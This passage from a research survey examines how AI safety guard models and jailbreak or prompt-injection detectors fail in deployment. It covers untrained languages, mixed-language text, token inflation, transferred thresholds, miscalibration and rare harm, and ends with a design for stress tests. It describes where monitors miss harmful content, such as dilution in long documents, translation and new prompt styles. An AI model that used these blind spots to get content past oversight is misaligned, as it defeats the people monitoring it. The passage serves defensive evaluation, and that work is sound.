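IndicGuard did worse in six related languages it was not trained on. Its F1 on prompts was 0.84 in Nepali, 0.83 in Assamese, 0.81 in Maithili, 0.79 in Sanskrit, 0.77 in Dogri and 0.75 in Konkani. Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss as marginal, at about 4% to 8%, but the Konkani score is almost 13 points below the average for the ten trained languages. Some of that loss may come from poorer translation into Konkani, but it is impossible to tell from these scores alone.

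The paper also reports that IndicGuard raised no false alarms on XSTest, but its percentages imply that only one of the 450 prompts was counted as safe. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The guard flagged 263 prompts, so at least 63 of those were safe, a false positive rate of at least 25%.

### Separating a harder language from a badly translated prompt

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, adapted item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. They treated chat models as the students and a safe response to a harmful prompt as a correct answer. The study measured refusals by chat models rather than the verdicts of guard models.

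The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

| Term | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safely the model responds in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe this model is in language L than in English |
| β_i | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | How much harder language L makes every prompt, for every model |
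| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in language L |
| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The three terms that depend on language are zero in English. Suppose α is 1 and the model's θ is 2 units above the prompt's β. The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(2), or 88%. It falls to 82% in a language with a γ of 0.5, and to 50% if the prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in that language. A high γ suggests that the language is hard for models, whereas a high τ is a reason to inspect one translated prompt.

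Difficulty can't be divided between γ and τ from the responses alone, because raising a language's γ by 1 and lowering every τ in that language by 1 would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed equally hard in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values are small. In simulations based on their real data, between 3% and 27% of the prompts chosen this way were harder or easier in some languages, so the division is approximate.

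One study fitted a statistical model to 1.9 million responses to MultiJail from 61 configurations of 16 chat models, where a configuration is a model with particular sampling settings. Earlier work had found chat models less safe in low-resource languages, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the 61 results are not independent. Counting only one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models.

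Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A model could seem safer in Bengali just because it didn't understand the question, but a check found signs of this in only about 2% of Grok's responses.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered more for the extreme cases. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found problems in 106, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. One translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up, so answering that prompt would not be a safety failure. The raters also reviewed 30 prompts that had a high τ despite a perfect translation, and judged that 12 involved something culturally foreign or sounded less threatening in the new language. A high τ is therefore a reason to check the translation, but doesn't prove that it is bad.

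The same formula could describe guards if "the model responds safely" were replaced with "the guard flags the prompt". It would then also have to be fitted to safe prompts, because otherwise a guard could appear more able just by flagging more prompts.

### Text that mixes languages

Many people switch languages within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. They may also type one language in another's script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. Mustafa and Wu describe such mixing as common in everyday language in much of the world.

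Kumar and colleagues tested guards on Aegis 1.0 in English, in translation and in a constructed mixed-language version. The table shows some of the F1 scores in percent.

| Guard | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| DuoGuard | 83.4 | 59.1 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |

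Ten of the 11 classifiers did better on the mixed-language version than on the translated one, probably because familiar English words remained. They would lose that advantage on text that mixes Tamil with Malayalam.

Another set of mixed-language prompts was harder for some guards. Researchers used GPT-4 to combine several translations of each harmful request into one prompt, to test chat models' defences. MD-Judge's F1 fell from 91 on the English prompts to 50 on the mixed ones, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at about 80. Bilingual people rarely mix languages this way, so the result is weak evidence of how a guard would handle an ordinary message in Hindi and English. The set also can't be used to measure how often such messages trigger false alarms, which are the more likely error for most users.

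### The same message in more tokens

Translating a message also changes its length in tokens. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, chosen mainly by how often they occur in the text used to build it. A common English word is often a single token, while a word from a language that was rare in that text may break into many. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes for unfamiliar text also need more tokens for Hindi than for English, because the standard encoding stores a basic Latin letter as one byte and a Devanagari letter as three.

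Bansal and Mishra suggest that this fragmentation explains CREST's weak results in Icelandic, whose words take many endings, but they did not test this. Slovenian words also take many endings, and CREST did about as well in Slovenian as in English, so fragmentation may be only part of the reason.

Text that takes more tokens in one language than in another can cause the same problems as a long input, even when it looks short to a reader. Suppose a harmless document fills ten windows in English and takes two and a half times as many tokens in another language. With a false positive rate of 1% per window and independent errors, the guard would wrongly flag about 10% of such documents in English and 22% in the other language. An operator might conclude that the guard handles the second language poorly, although its false positive rate per window is the same in both.

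Truncation has a similar effect, because a limit that leaves an English message intact may remove the end of its translation. IndicGuard's training examples could be at most 2,048 tokens long, including a list of 23 harm categories as well as the conversation. A conversation that fits within that limit in English may not fit in Malayalam.

Comparing languages on matched translations therefore mixes two effects, because both the language and the number of tokens change. Cutting the texts to equal token counts would remove the difference in length, but the guard would then receive less of the content in some languages. Testing each language at several lengths avoids having to choose between equal length and equal content. In the earlier tests with long Chinese filler, for example, detection fell with length much as it did in English.

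## New prompts, transferred thresholds and rare harm: why benchmark scores misstate deployed error

A guard can make more errors in use than on a benchmark even when every input is short, in English and in the usual format. The prompts may be unfamiliar, the threshold may have been chosen for different texts, and harmful inputs may be much rarer than in the benchmark. Testers can easily mistake the effects of these differences for effects of length or format. For example, if a tester compares one-line public prompts with newly written long documents, the guard's score may fall partly because the documents are new.

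### Public prompts and newly written ones

Young compared guards on two sets of single-turn English prompts, one of 1,300 from public collections and one of 145 written for the study. The table shows results for five guards, in percent. Accuracy is hard to compare between the sets because 38% of the public prompts are safe, compared with 7% of the new ones. The last two columns therefore give unsafe recall, calculated from Young's totals. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten safe prompts in the new set.

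| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

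Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell by 57 points on the new ones. Its recall fell just as steeply, so the different mix of safe and unsafe prompts explains almost none of the drop. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, nearly all because of the mix. It caught about a fifth of the unsafe prompts in both sets, but it passes almost all safe prompts, and the public set has more of them.

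Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 points, and Young considers it the best at generalizing. But it wrongly flagged 26% of the safe prompts, and on more than a third of the unsafe ones it apparently gave no verdict that Young's software could read. Its small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes new kinds of harm.

Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, which would inflate their scores. This would fit the results, since the guards with the highest recall on public prompts lost the most on new ones. But a guard that had learned the general style of public jailbreaks without seeing these prompts could lose just as much. When Oblakov and colleagues removed overlapping items from a test of their own guard, its scores barely changed, so a familiar style may matter more than memorized items. Testing guards on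 new prompts in the same style as the public ones would help settle the question, because a guard that had only memorized the old prompts would fail on these too.

Most of the unsafe public prompts are well-known jailbreaks, while many of the new prompts place a request in an office or research setting. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). A guard could reasonably allow that question under its own policy, so policy shift may account for some of the errors. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the guards' developers may have defined unsafe prompts differently.

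Young puts the margin of error for the new set of 145 prompts at 8.2 points either way, far too little to explain a fall of 57 points. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem than the set's small size, because Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to get past guards. Qwen3Guard's 34% accuracy on this one set of difficult prompts therefore can't serve as an estimate of its accuracy in use.

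### Simple classifiers on unseen datasets

In February 2025, Zizzo and colleagues found a much smaller loss of recall. They trained four simple classifiers on 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, then tested the classifiers on held-out items from those datasets and on nine datasets not used in training. The table shows the results in percent, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

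| Classifier | Recall, familiar datasets | Recall, unseen | False positive rate, familiar | False positive rate, unseen | Precision, familiar | Precision, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 97.8 | 53.3 |
| BERT | 91.7 | 74.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 97.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2 | 85.9 | 75.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 68.8 |
| Random forest on single words | 61.8 | 39.6 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 |

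DeBERTa, a small encoder, kept most of its recall on unseen prompts, and its AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976, but its precision fell by almost half. Part of that drop came from the share of unsafe prompts, which was 16% in the familiar test items but 3.5% in the unseen ones. With an unchanged false positive rate, this difference would have lowered precision from 98% to about 89%. The rest of the drop came from the false positive rate, which rose sevenfold.

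On the same unseen datasets, Llama Guard 2 caught 50% of the unsafe prompts and Granite Guardian 3.0 caught 94%, both with lower precision than DeBERTa. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that the small classifiers may have succeeded either because public data already covers the range of attacks well enough or because it is too narrow to show where larger guards do better.

Young's results favour the second explanation. The unseen datasets were still public collections, and their jailbreaks and harmful requests resembled those in the training data. DeBERTa was therefore tested on new prompts of mostly familiar kinds, whereas Young also changed the kind of prompt. Both results make sense if classifiers recognize harmful requests mainly in the styles they were trained on. However, the unseen datasets contained only 376 unsafe prompts, and Young's new set only 135.

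### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

To get a false positive rate of, say, 5%, an operator can score a collection of safe texts and set the threshold at the score that 95% of them fall below. The rate stays at 5% in real use only if the safe texts there have similar scores.

Suppose the scores of safe texts in a benchmark follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above their average, so 5% of them exceed it. If safe texts in real use score one standard deviation higher, about 26% of them will exceed it.

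Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured the problem in *Beyond AUROC* (2026), using detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless ToxicChat prompts from real users. They also set thresholds directly on ToxicChat. The table shows the results for one detector, a linear probe, in percent, with detection rates averaged over 12 kinds of published attack.

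| Model the probe reads | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False positives on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 2.8 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna | 16.4 | about 5 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

The Dolly threshold produced two to four times as many false alarms as intended. Resetting it on real prompts fixed that, but the probe then missed far more attacks, so its high detection rates had depended on flagging too many harmless users. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated another detector on equally small samples from ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, so the small size of the Dolly sample didn't cause the excess false alarms. Thresholds also carried over better between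 ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real chat.

A small change in the threshold can sharply change the detection rate. For one detector and one kind of attack, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. This jump isn't visible in the AUROC for that combination, which was 0.94. At a stricter target of 1% false positives, none of the detectors that read internal activity caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although the best average AUROC was 0.96.

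A threshold can also work in most new settings and fail badly in a few. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a probe's threshold for 5% false positives in one of 20 subject areas and applied it to each of the others. The median false positive rate in the new area was 7%, but in about one in 20 pairs of areas it was 26% or more. A developer who checked only one or two new subjects would probably conclude that the threshold was fine.

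When several properties of the input change together, a threshold's failure can't be attributed to any one of them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold that produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On replies to new request templates that drew on new source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Because templates and formats both changed, the result is weak evidence about the effect of format alone.

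### The detector that flagged every harmless conversation

Mishra and colleagues used CoSafe to choose a threshold at which a conversation detector would catch 90% of unsafe conversations. When they applied that threshold to 120 harmless ShareGPT conversations, the detector flagged all of them.

The detector's score rises as a conversation drifts from its opening subject. The CoSafe conversations in the comparison group all have a single turn, so they can't drift, and they scored close to zero. This put the threshold at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, low enough for ordinary changes of subject to exceed it.

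A different threshold would not have fixed this detector. Its AUROC on CoSafe was 0.9999, but it fell to 0.08 when Mishra and colleagues compared only conversations with three user turns, which means harmless conversations nearly always scored higher than unsafe ones. The false alarms occurred because the detector was mostly measuring changes of subject.

Mishra and colleagues recommend using harmless chat instead to set the threshold for later, trained detectors. One of these detectors flagged 80% of harmless ShareGPT conversations at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold until it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations reduced recall to 64%.

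They report a better result for another version, in which a higher threshold cut false alarms from 100% to zero while recall rose from 90% to 100%. A higher threshold can't raise recall on a fixed set of scores, because it never flags more inputs. The 90% may be the target rather than a measured result.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match the true frequency of unsafe inputs, so that 90% of the inputs scored 0.9 are unsafe. With calibrated scores, an operator could choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

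WildGuard had the smallest average calibration gap on prompts, 14.4 points, but its gap ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points across benchmarks. On OpenAI Moderation, the gap was 9.0 points for the original Llama Guard and 33.8 for WildGuard, while on HarmBench it was 68.1 for Llama Guard and 6.3 for WildGuard. A developer who picked the better-calibrated of these two guards on one benchmark would get the one with the larger gap on the other.

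The guards were also mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. When scores cluster near 0 and 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 may change few verdicts. An operator who wants noticeably fewer false alarms might need a threshold of 0.999, where small shifts in the guard's margin have a large effect.

Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling can reduce the gap, especially for responses. The method divides the guard's logits by a single number chosen on labelled examples, which makes the scores less extreme without changing the inputs' ranking or which of them score above 0.5. The correction may not hold on other data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a probe corrected by a similar method had a calibration gap of 2.3 points in its own subject area and 15.6 points in others.

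A score that is perfectly calibrated on a test set overstates the risk when unsafe inputs are rarer in real use. On a test set that is half unsafe, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the input is unsafe. If only one input in a thousand is unsafe in real use, and nothing else changes, the odds become 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of the inputs with that score are unsafe.

### When one input in a thousand is unsafe

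The same arithmetic applies to a guard's verdicts. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a guard has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would be excellent on most benchmarks. If 1,000 of a million inputs are unsafe, it catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

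| Share of inputs that are unsafe | Precision | False alarms for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, a balanced test | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 7%, about the share in ToxicChat | 87% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 |

The guard has the same recall and false positive rate in every row. When one input in a thousand is unsafe, the operator would have to reduce the false positive rate to 0.09%, without losing recall, to make half of the guard's flags correct. Catching every unsafe input instead would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

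How much this matters depends on what the system does after a flag. If it blocks the request, it stops 11 harmless requests for each harmful one. If it only sends the text to a slower, more accurate classifier, 8% precision may be acceptable, because the second classifier has to read only about 1% of the traffic.

### False alarms depend on which safe inputs are tested

A guard's false positive rate depends on how difficult the safe inputs are. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often guards blocked harmful prompts than safe ones. For one text guard, the difference was 87 percentage points with ordinary safe prompts and 22 points with safe prompts chosen to be difficult. For a second guard, the differences were 80 and 71 points. If the harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, the false positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult safe prompts for the first guard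 and 9 points higher for the second.

Specialist subjects can have a similar effect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% on much harder chemistry questions from GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones didn't understand the chemistry well enough.

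A benchmark can overstate or understate a classifier's false alarm rate in deployment. XSTest probably overstates the rate for everyday chat because its safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. A test on everyday chat would understate the rate for a chemistry department. If the short inputs in a test are simple questions and the long ones are technical reports, the tester could also mistake the effect of technical content for an effect of length.

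### Rates that Anthropic has published for live traffic

Anthropic has published several rates for classifiers on its own traffic, which measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

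Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a flag rate of 0.05% for a later system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured this rate in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. They had used public data to choose thresholds for earlier versions, setting them to flag or refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and then checked the final system on live traffic.

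A flag rate counts correct flags as well as false alarms. When harm is rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so 0.05% means that at most about one harmless exchange in 2,000 triggers a flag. The figure doesn't measure recall, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero. It also covers only one narrow area of harm, and a guard that also enforces rules on harassment, fraud and self-harm would normally flag more.

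The rate also depends on which stage of the system is measured. In one of the earlier versions, a classifier that used little compute read everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, which made the final decision. An operator could truthfully report a flag rate of 10% for the first stage and a far lower refusal rate for the whole system.

The most recent figure comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which has Claude assess each conversation for misuse immediately after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method's recall against a stronger classifier's flags was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, at a false positive rate of 1%.

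The correct answers here come from a stronger classifier, so the 78% measures agreement with it. Harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower the figure, and finding them would require people to label a sample of unflagged traffic. Some apparent false positives may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier overlooked. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

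If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about 7% of flags would be correct at 78% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Self-assessment gives each conversation a priority score, so human reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

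## Designing a stress test: what to vary, what to hold fixed and how many examples to use

A stress test should show which change to an input made a guard fail, and how much that change raised its error rates. Each published study varies only a few properties of the input, so a fuller test has to combine those properties and fill some gaps. The table lists properties worth varying and labels the levels with no published precedent as proposals.

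| Factor | Suggested levels | Where the levels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | The item alone, 2,048 words, 16,384 words, the longest inputs in the deployment | Chen and colleagues used eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words; the deployment's own maximum is a proposal |
| Unsafe share of the text | One copy of the item, or eight | Proposal |
| Position of the item | Start, middle, end | Chen and colleagues used five positions |
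| Filler | Encyclopedia text, conversation, source code, the operator's own documents | Chen and colleagues used the first three; the operator's documents are a proposal |
| User messages | 1, 8, 50 | Mishra and colleagues used eight; 50 is a proposal |
| Retrieved passages | 0, 1, 5 | She and colleagues used between one and ten |
| Form of an agent's action | JSON, Python, shell | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |
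| Language | English, a second language, a mixture of both | Kumar and colleagues |
| What the guard checks | Prompt, response, action | Chen and colleagues for prompts and responses, Demirkiran and Ernstberger for actions |

The input lengths tested should match those expected in deployment where possible. A coding agent needs a test near 120,000 tokens, while a homework helper may never receive 16,384 words.

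The length of the item also matters because it determines what share of the text is unsafe. Chen and colleagues report that prompts average 8 words in XSTest, 28 in ToxicChat, 45 in Aegis 2.0 and 182 in S-Eval. In a text of 16,384 words, an average S-Eval prompt takes up 1.1% and an average XSTest prompt 0.05%. In their test, guards caught 74% of unsafe prompts that made up at least half of the text and 32% of those that made up less than 0.5%. A tester should therefore choose safe and unsafe items of similar length, preferably from the same sources. Otherwise, the error rates for safe and unsafe items will be measured at different degrees of dilution.

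### One item, several versions

The most useful rule is to present the same labelled item in several ways and compare the classifier's verdicts. If recall is lower on the long versions than on the short ones, harder or less familiar questions can't be the reason. ToolRosetta follows this rule for agent actions. LongGuard follows it only in part, and using the same items at every length would be a simple improvement.

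A stress test should change only one thing at a time. When She et al. varied the number of passages shown to response guards, they reused the same answers, which the models had written with five passages in context. Generating new answers for each number of passages would have changed the text being judged as well as the documents.

The tester should keep everything about the guard fixed, including its version, template, policy text, threshold, output limit and rule for splitting long inputs. The tester should also decide in advance how to count invalid verdicts. To compare two splitting rules, an operator can run both on the same inputs as a separate experiment.

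Guards that run on another company's servers may change during the test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends grouping the runs that belong together and shuffling the order within each group. For a guard, this means sending all versions of an item at about the same time, in random order. If the short texts ran in one week and the long ones in the next, an update to the guard could look like an effect of length.

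Every set of versions also needs a placebo, such as the trailing space in ToolRosetta, to show how many verdicts change after an edit that shouldn't matter. It should also include the item alone, to show whether the guard fails to recognize the harm at all or misses it only when other text surrounds it. Heimann and colleagues tested detectors on instructions both alone and planted in contracts. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four most explicit instructions when they stood alone. When those three were planted in contracts that it didn't flag without them, it flagged only 2% of the contracts.

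Safe items should go into the same places in the same filler as unsafe ones, because a guard may react to the insertion itself. Heimann and colleagues measured how well detectors ranked an altered contract above its original, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On the public contracts, the Horizon Labs guard scored 0.89 for hostile passages and 0.73 for harmless ones, so part of its apparent ability to detect hostile passages was a response to any edit.

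### Separating length from dilution

LongGuard's control repeats the unsafe item until it fills the text, which removes dilution but also puts harmful text in every position. A smaller change, proposed here, would avoid this problem with only three versions of each item. The table shows these versions for a 64-word item, which is always in the middle of the text.

| Version | Total words | Copies of the item | Unsafe share |
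|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,048 | 1 | 3.1% |
| B | 16,384 | 8, one after another | 3.1% |
| C | 16,384 | 1 | 0.4% |

The unsafe share of an input is cw/L, where w is the length of the unsafe item, c is the number of copies and L is the total length. Version B is eight times as long as version A and has eight times as many copies, so both have the same unsafe share for any w. A fall in recall from A to B therefore measures the effect of length at a constant share. Version C is as long as B but has a smaller unsafe share, so a fall from B to C measures the effect of dilution.

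This comparison doesn't fully separate length from dilution. Repeating the request makes it easier to recognize, as in LongGuard's control, so the comparison probably understates the effect of length and overstates the effect of dilution. Using eight different requests would avoid the repetition, but some would be easier to recognize than others.

### Keeping the labels valid

All of these comparisons assume that the correct label stays the same. How to check this depends on the change.

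For code, a program can convert each new version back into a call and discard any that doesn't match the original, as ToolRosetta's did. Plain English is harder to check this way. After Gemini had rewritten agent actions as sentences, Demirkiran and Ernstberger asked another Gemini model to recover the tool and its arguments from each sentence. It recovered the exact call from 1,745 of 1,921 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 573 of the 600 it checked.

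Another Claude model reviewed the 185 sentences on which either checker had failed. It accepted 183, repaired one and rejected one. Most of the failures were therefore mistakes by the checkers, such as copying a full stop into a value. Automatic checking seems to be a good way to find suspicious items, but no person took part in this review. Having people review a few dozen of the sentences would have shown whether they agreed with the model's decisions.

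Native speakers have to check the translations. They should judge separately whether the translation means the same as the original and whether the request would break the policy as a speaker of that language would understand it. If translation problems as common as those in the study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues made 11% of a test's unsafe items harmless, a perfect guard would appear to have 89% recall.

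Small samples can miss such problems. Kumar and colleagues had speakers of each language check 50 translations. If 5% of all translations were faulty, a sample of that size would contain no faulty ones about 8% of the time. It is reasonable to check every unsafe item but only a few hundred safe ones, since a safe request usually remains safe when translated poorly. The test should also include some text that people originally wrote in the second language.

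Harmful passages in long documents need human review as well, because the surrounding text can make a passage acceptable under the policy. Reviewers need to see the policy, the passage, the paragraphs around it and the type of document, but they should not see the guard's verdict. Two reviewers should judge each item independently, and the main results should exclude items they disagree on. Using the same filler document for an item at every length reduces the review work, because much of the text near the passage stays the same.

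Taking text out of its context can also make a label wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues found that Aegis 2.0 contains fragments such as "Are you doing well today?" labeled unsafe because annotators had judged the whole conversation. A guard that correctly passes such a fragment on its own is scored as having missed unsafe content. Reviewers should therefore read every item by itself before anyone adds filler.

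### Safe items and natural long documents

Each stratum needs safe items as well as unsafe ones, so that a guard can't do well just by flagging every long text.

The choice of filler can make the false positive rate on long texts look too low. Chen and colleagues filtered their Wikipedia text with guards from the same list as those they tested. This helps keep unsafe text from being labeled safe, but it also removes the safe text most likely to cause false positives. It would be better to have people choose the safe documents, or to filter with a guard that isn't being tested.

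Many of the safe documents should mention sensitive subjects, such as hospital overdose protocols, court judgments, war reporting, crime novels, chemical safety sheets and reports on security incidents. A guard that correctly passes documents about gardening may still flag these. The mix should resemble what the operator's users send, since a set of only difficult documents would overstate the false alarm rate.

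A stress test should include both natural and synthetic long inputs because they test different abilities. A guard could do well on the long Aegis 2.0 prompts that Ronchetti used, which are harmful throughout, and still miss a single harmful paragraph in a contract. Chen and colleagues used mostly synthetic texts and list naturally occurring long data as future work.

Real documents can be short. Of the proprietary contracts used by Heimann and colleagues, 12% fit into a single 512-token window. Testers should sort natural documents into length bands, as Ronchetti did with prompts, and collect examples for each band separately.

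To avoid near-duplicates, Ronchetti removed any test prompt that shared its first 200 characters with one of the guard's stored examples. Near-duplicates also matter when researchers use part of the test set to choose a threshold. All versions of an item must then go on the same side of the split, or the threshold will be tuned to items that appear again in the test.

### How many items a stratum needs

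Suppose an operator expects a false positive rate of about 1% and wants to measure it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. Su (2024), in *Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion*, gives the standard formula:

n = p(1 − p)(z/E)²

Here p is the expected rate, E is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The calculation is

n = 0.01 × 0.99 × (1.96/0.005)² = 0.0099 × 153,664 ≈ 1,522,

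so each stratum needs about 1,500 safe items. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Quantity | Expected rate | Margin in points | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.5 | 1,522 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.5 | 3,012 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1 | 1,825 |
| Unsafe recall | 80% | 5 | 246 |
| Unsafe recall | 50% | 5 | 385 |

The number of items needed depends on a guess about the rate. If the operator knows only a range for the rate, Su recommends using the value in that range closest to 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a range of 0.5% to 2%, that means 3,012 items. Recall needs fewer items because a margin of five points is usually good enough, and 400 unsafe items are enough to get that margin whatever the recall is.

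Much smaller samples say little about rare errors. A guard with a true false positive rate of 1% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarm at all on 300 safe items. The usual interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also becomes unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that with 100 items, such intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate p̂ is

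[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With one false alarm in 100 items, the usual interval for the false alarm rate runs from about −1% to 3%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. With 15 false alarms in 1,500 items, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 1.6%.

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for counting related observations as if they were separate. LongGuard has 1,600 safe texts at each length, but they contain only 800 distinct items, each used twice with different filler.

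Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a mathematics test of 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent made the standard error too small by a factor of 1.88, so they gave only as much precision as about 700 independent problems. In a guard test, 1,500 safe texts built from 100 contracts could likewise give far less precision than 1,500 independent texts, since the choice of contract can determine most of the score.

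Within a stratum, each of the 1,500 safe items should come from a different source and sit in a different filler document. The operator can reuse the same items in every other stratum, because comparisons between strata are between versions of the same item. The items therefore need to be collected and labelled only once.

Reusing the items also makes the comparisons more precise. Suppose recall on 400 unsafe items falls from 85% to 70% when the text gets longer. With different items at each length, the margin of error on the 15-point fall would be 5.7 points. Now suppose the items are the same, and the guard misses 64 that it caught before and catches four that it missed. If b is the number lost and c the number gained, the standard error of the change is

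√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(68 − 9) / 400 = 1.9 points,

which gives a margin of 3.8 points. Miller calls this reduction free, because it requires no additional items.

A margin of error describes only the uncertainty from drawing a sample. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Margin-of-error formulas give an estimate for the larger population, and they work only if the test items represent it fairly. For example, a sample of 1,500 homework questions can't give a good estimate of a classifier's accuracy on a law firm's questions.

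### Why nobody can run the full grid

A full grid tests every combination of levels. Heimann and colleagues used one to study the wording of single sentences, crossing six purposes, two addressees, two verbs, three openings and seven topics. This made 504 sentences, which any guard can score quickly.

The nine factors in the first table make 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 23,328 combinations. With 1,500 safe and 400 unsafe items in each, the guard would judge 44 million inputs. At a tenth of a second each, that would take 51 days, and long inputs take longer. Some combinations can't occur, since an item that stands alone has no position and only actions come in the three notations. But removing three quarters of the grid would still leave 11 million inputs. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in this way, lists the multiplying workload as one of its limitations.

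Changing one factor at a time requires far fewer strata. The tester chooses a baseline and then tries each other level separately, which takes one stratum for the baseline and 19 for the other levels. Krishnamachari considers this a good starting point when there are many factors, but warns that it can't detect interactions between factors.

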